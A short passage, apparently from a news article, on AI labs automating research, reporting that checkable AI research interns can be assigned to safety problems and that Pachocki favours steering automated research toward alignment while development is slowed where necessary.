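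A company can still get many of the benefits by assigning more AI research interns, whose work people can check, to safety problems. OpenAI says it gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved its research into more secure environments in August. The case for a fully autonomous researcher is weaker because a company would have to trust it to make judgments that the company can't yet verify.

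Pachocki favors directing automated research towards alignment while companies and governments coordinate to slow development where necessary. He doubts that any lab can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.
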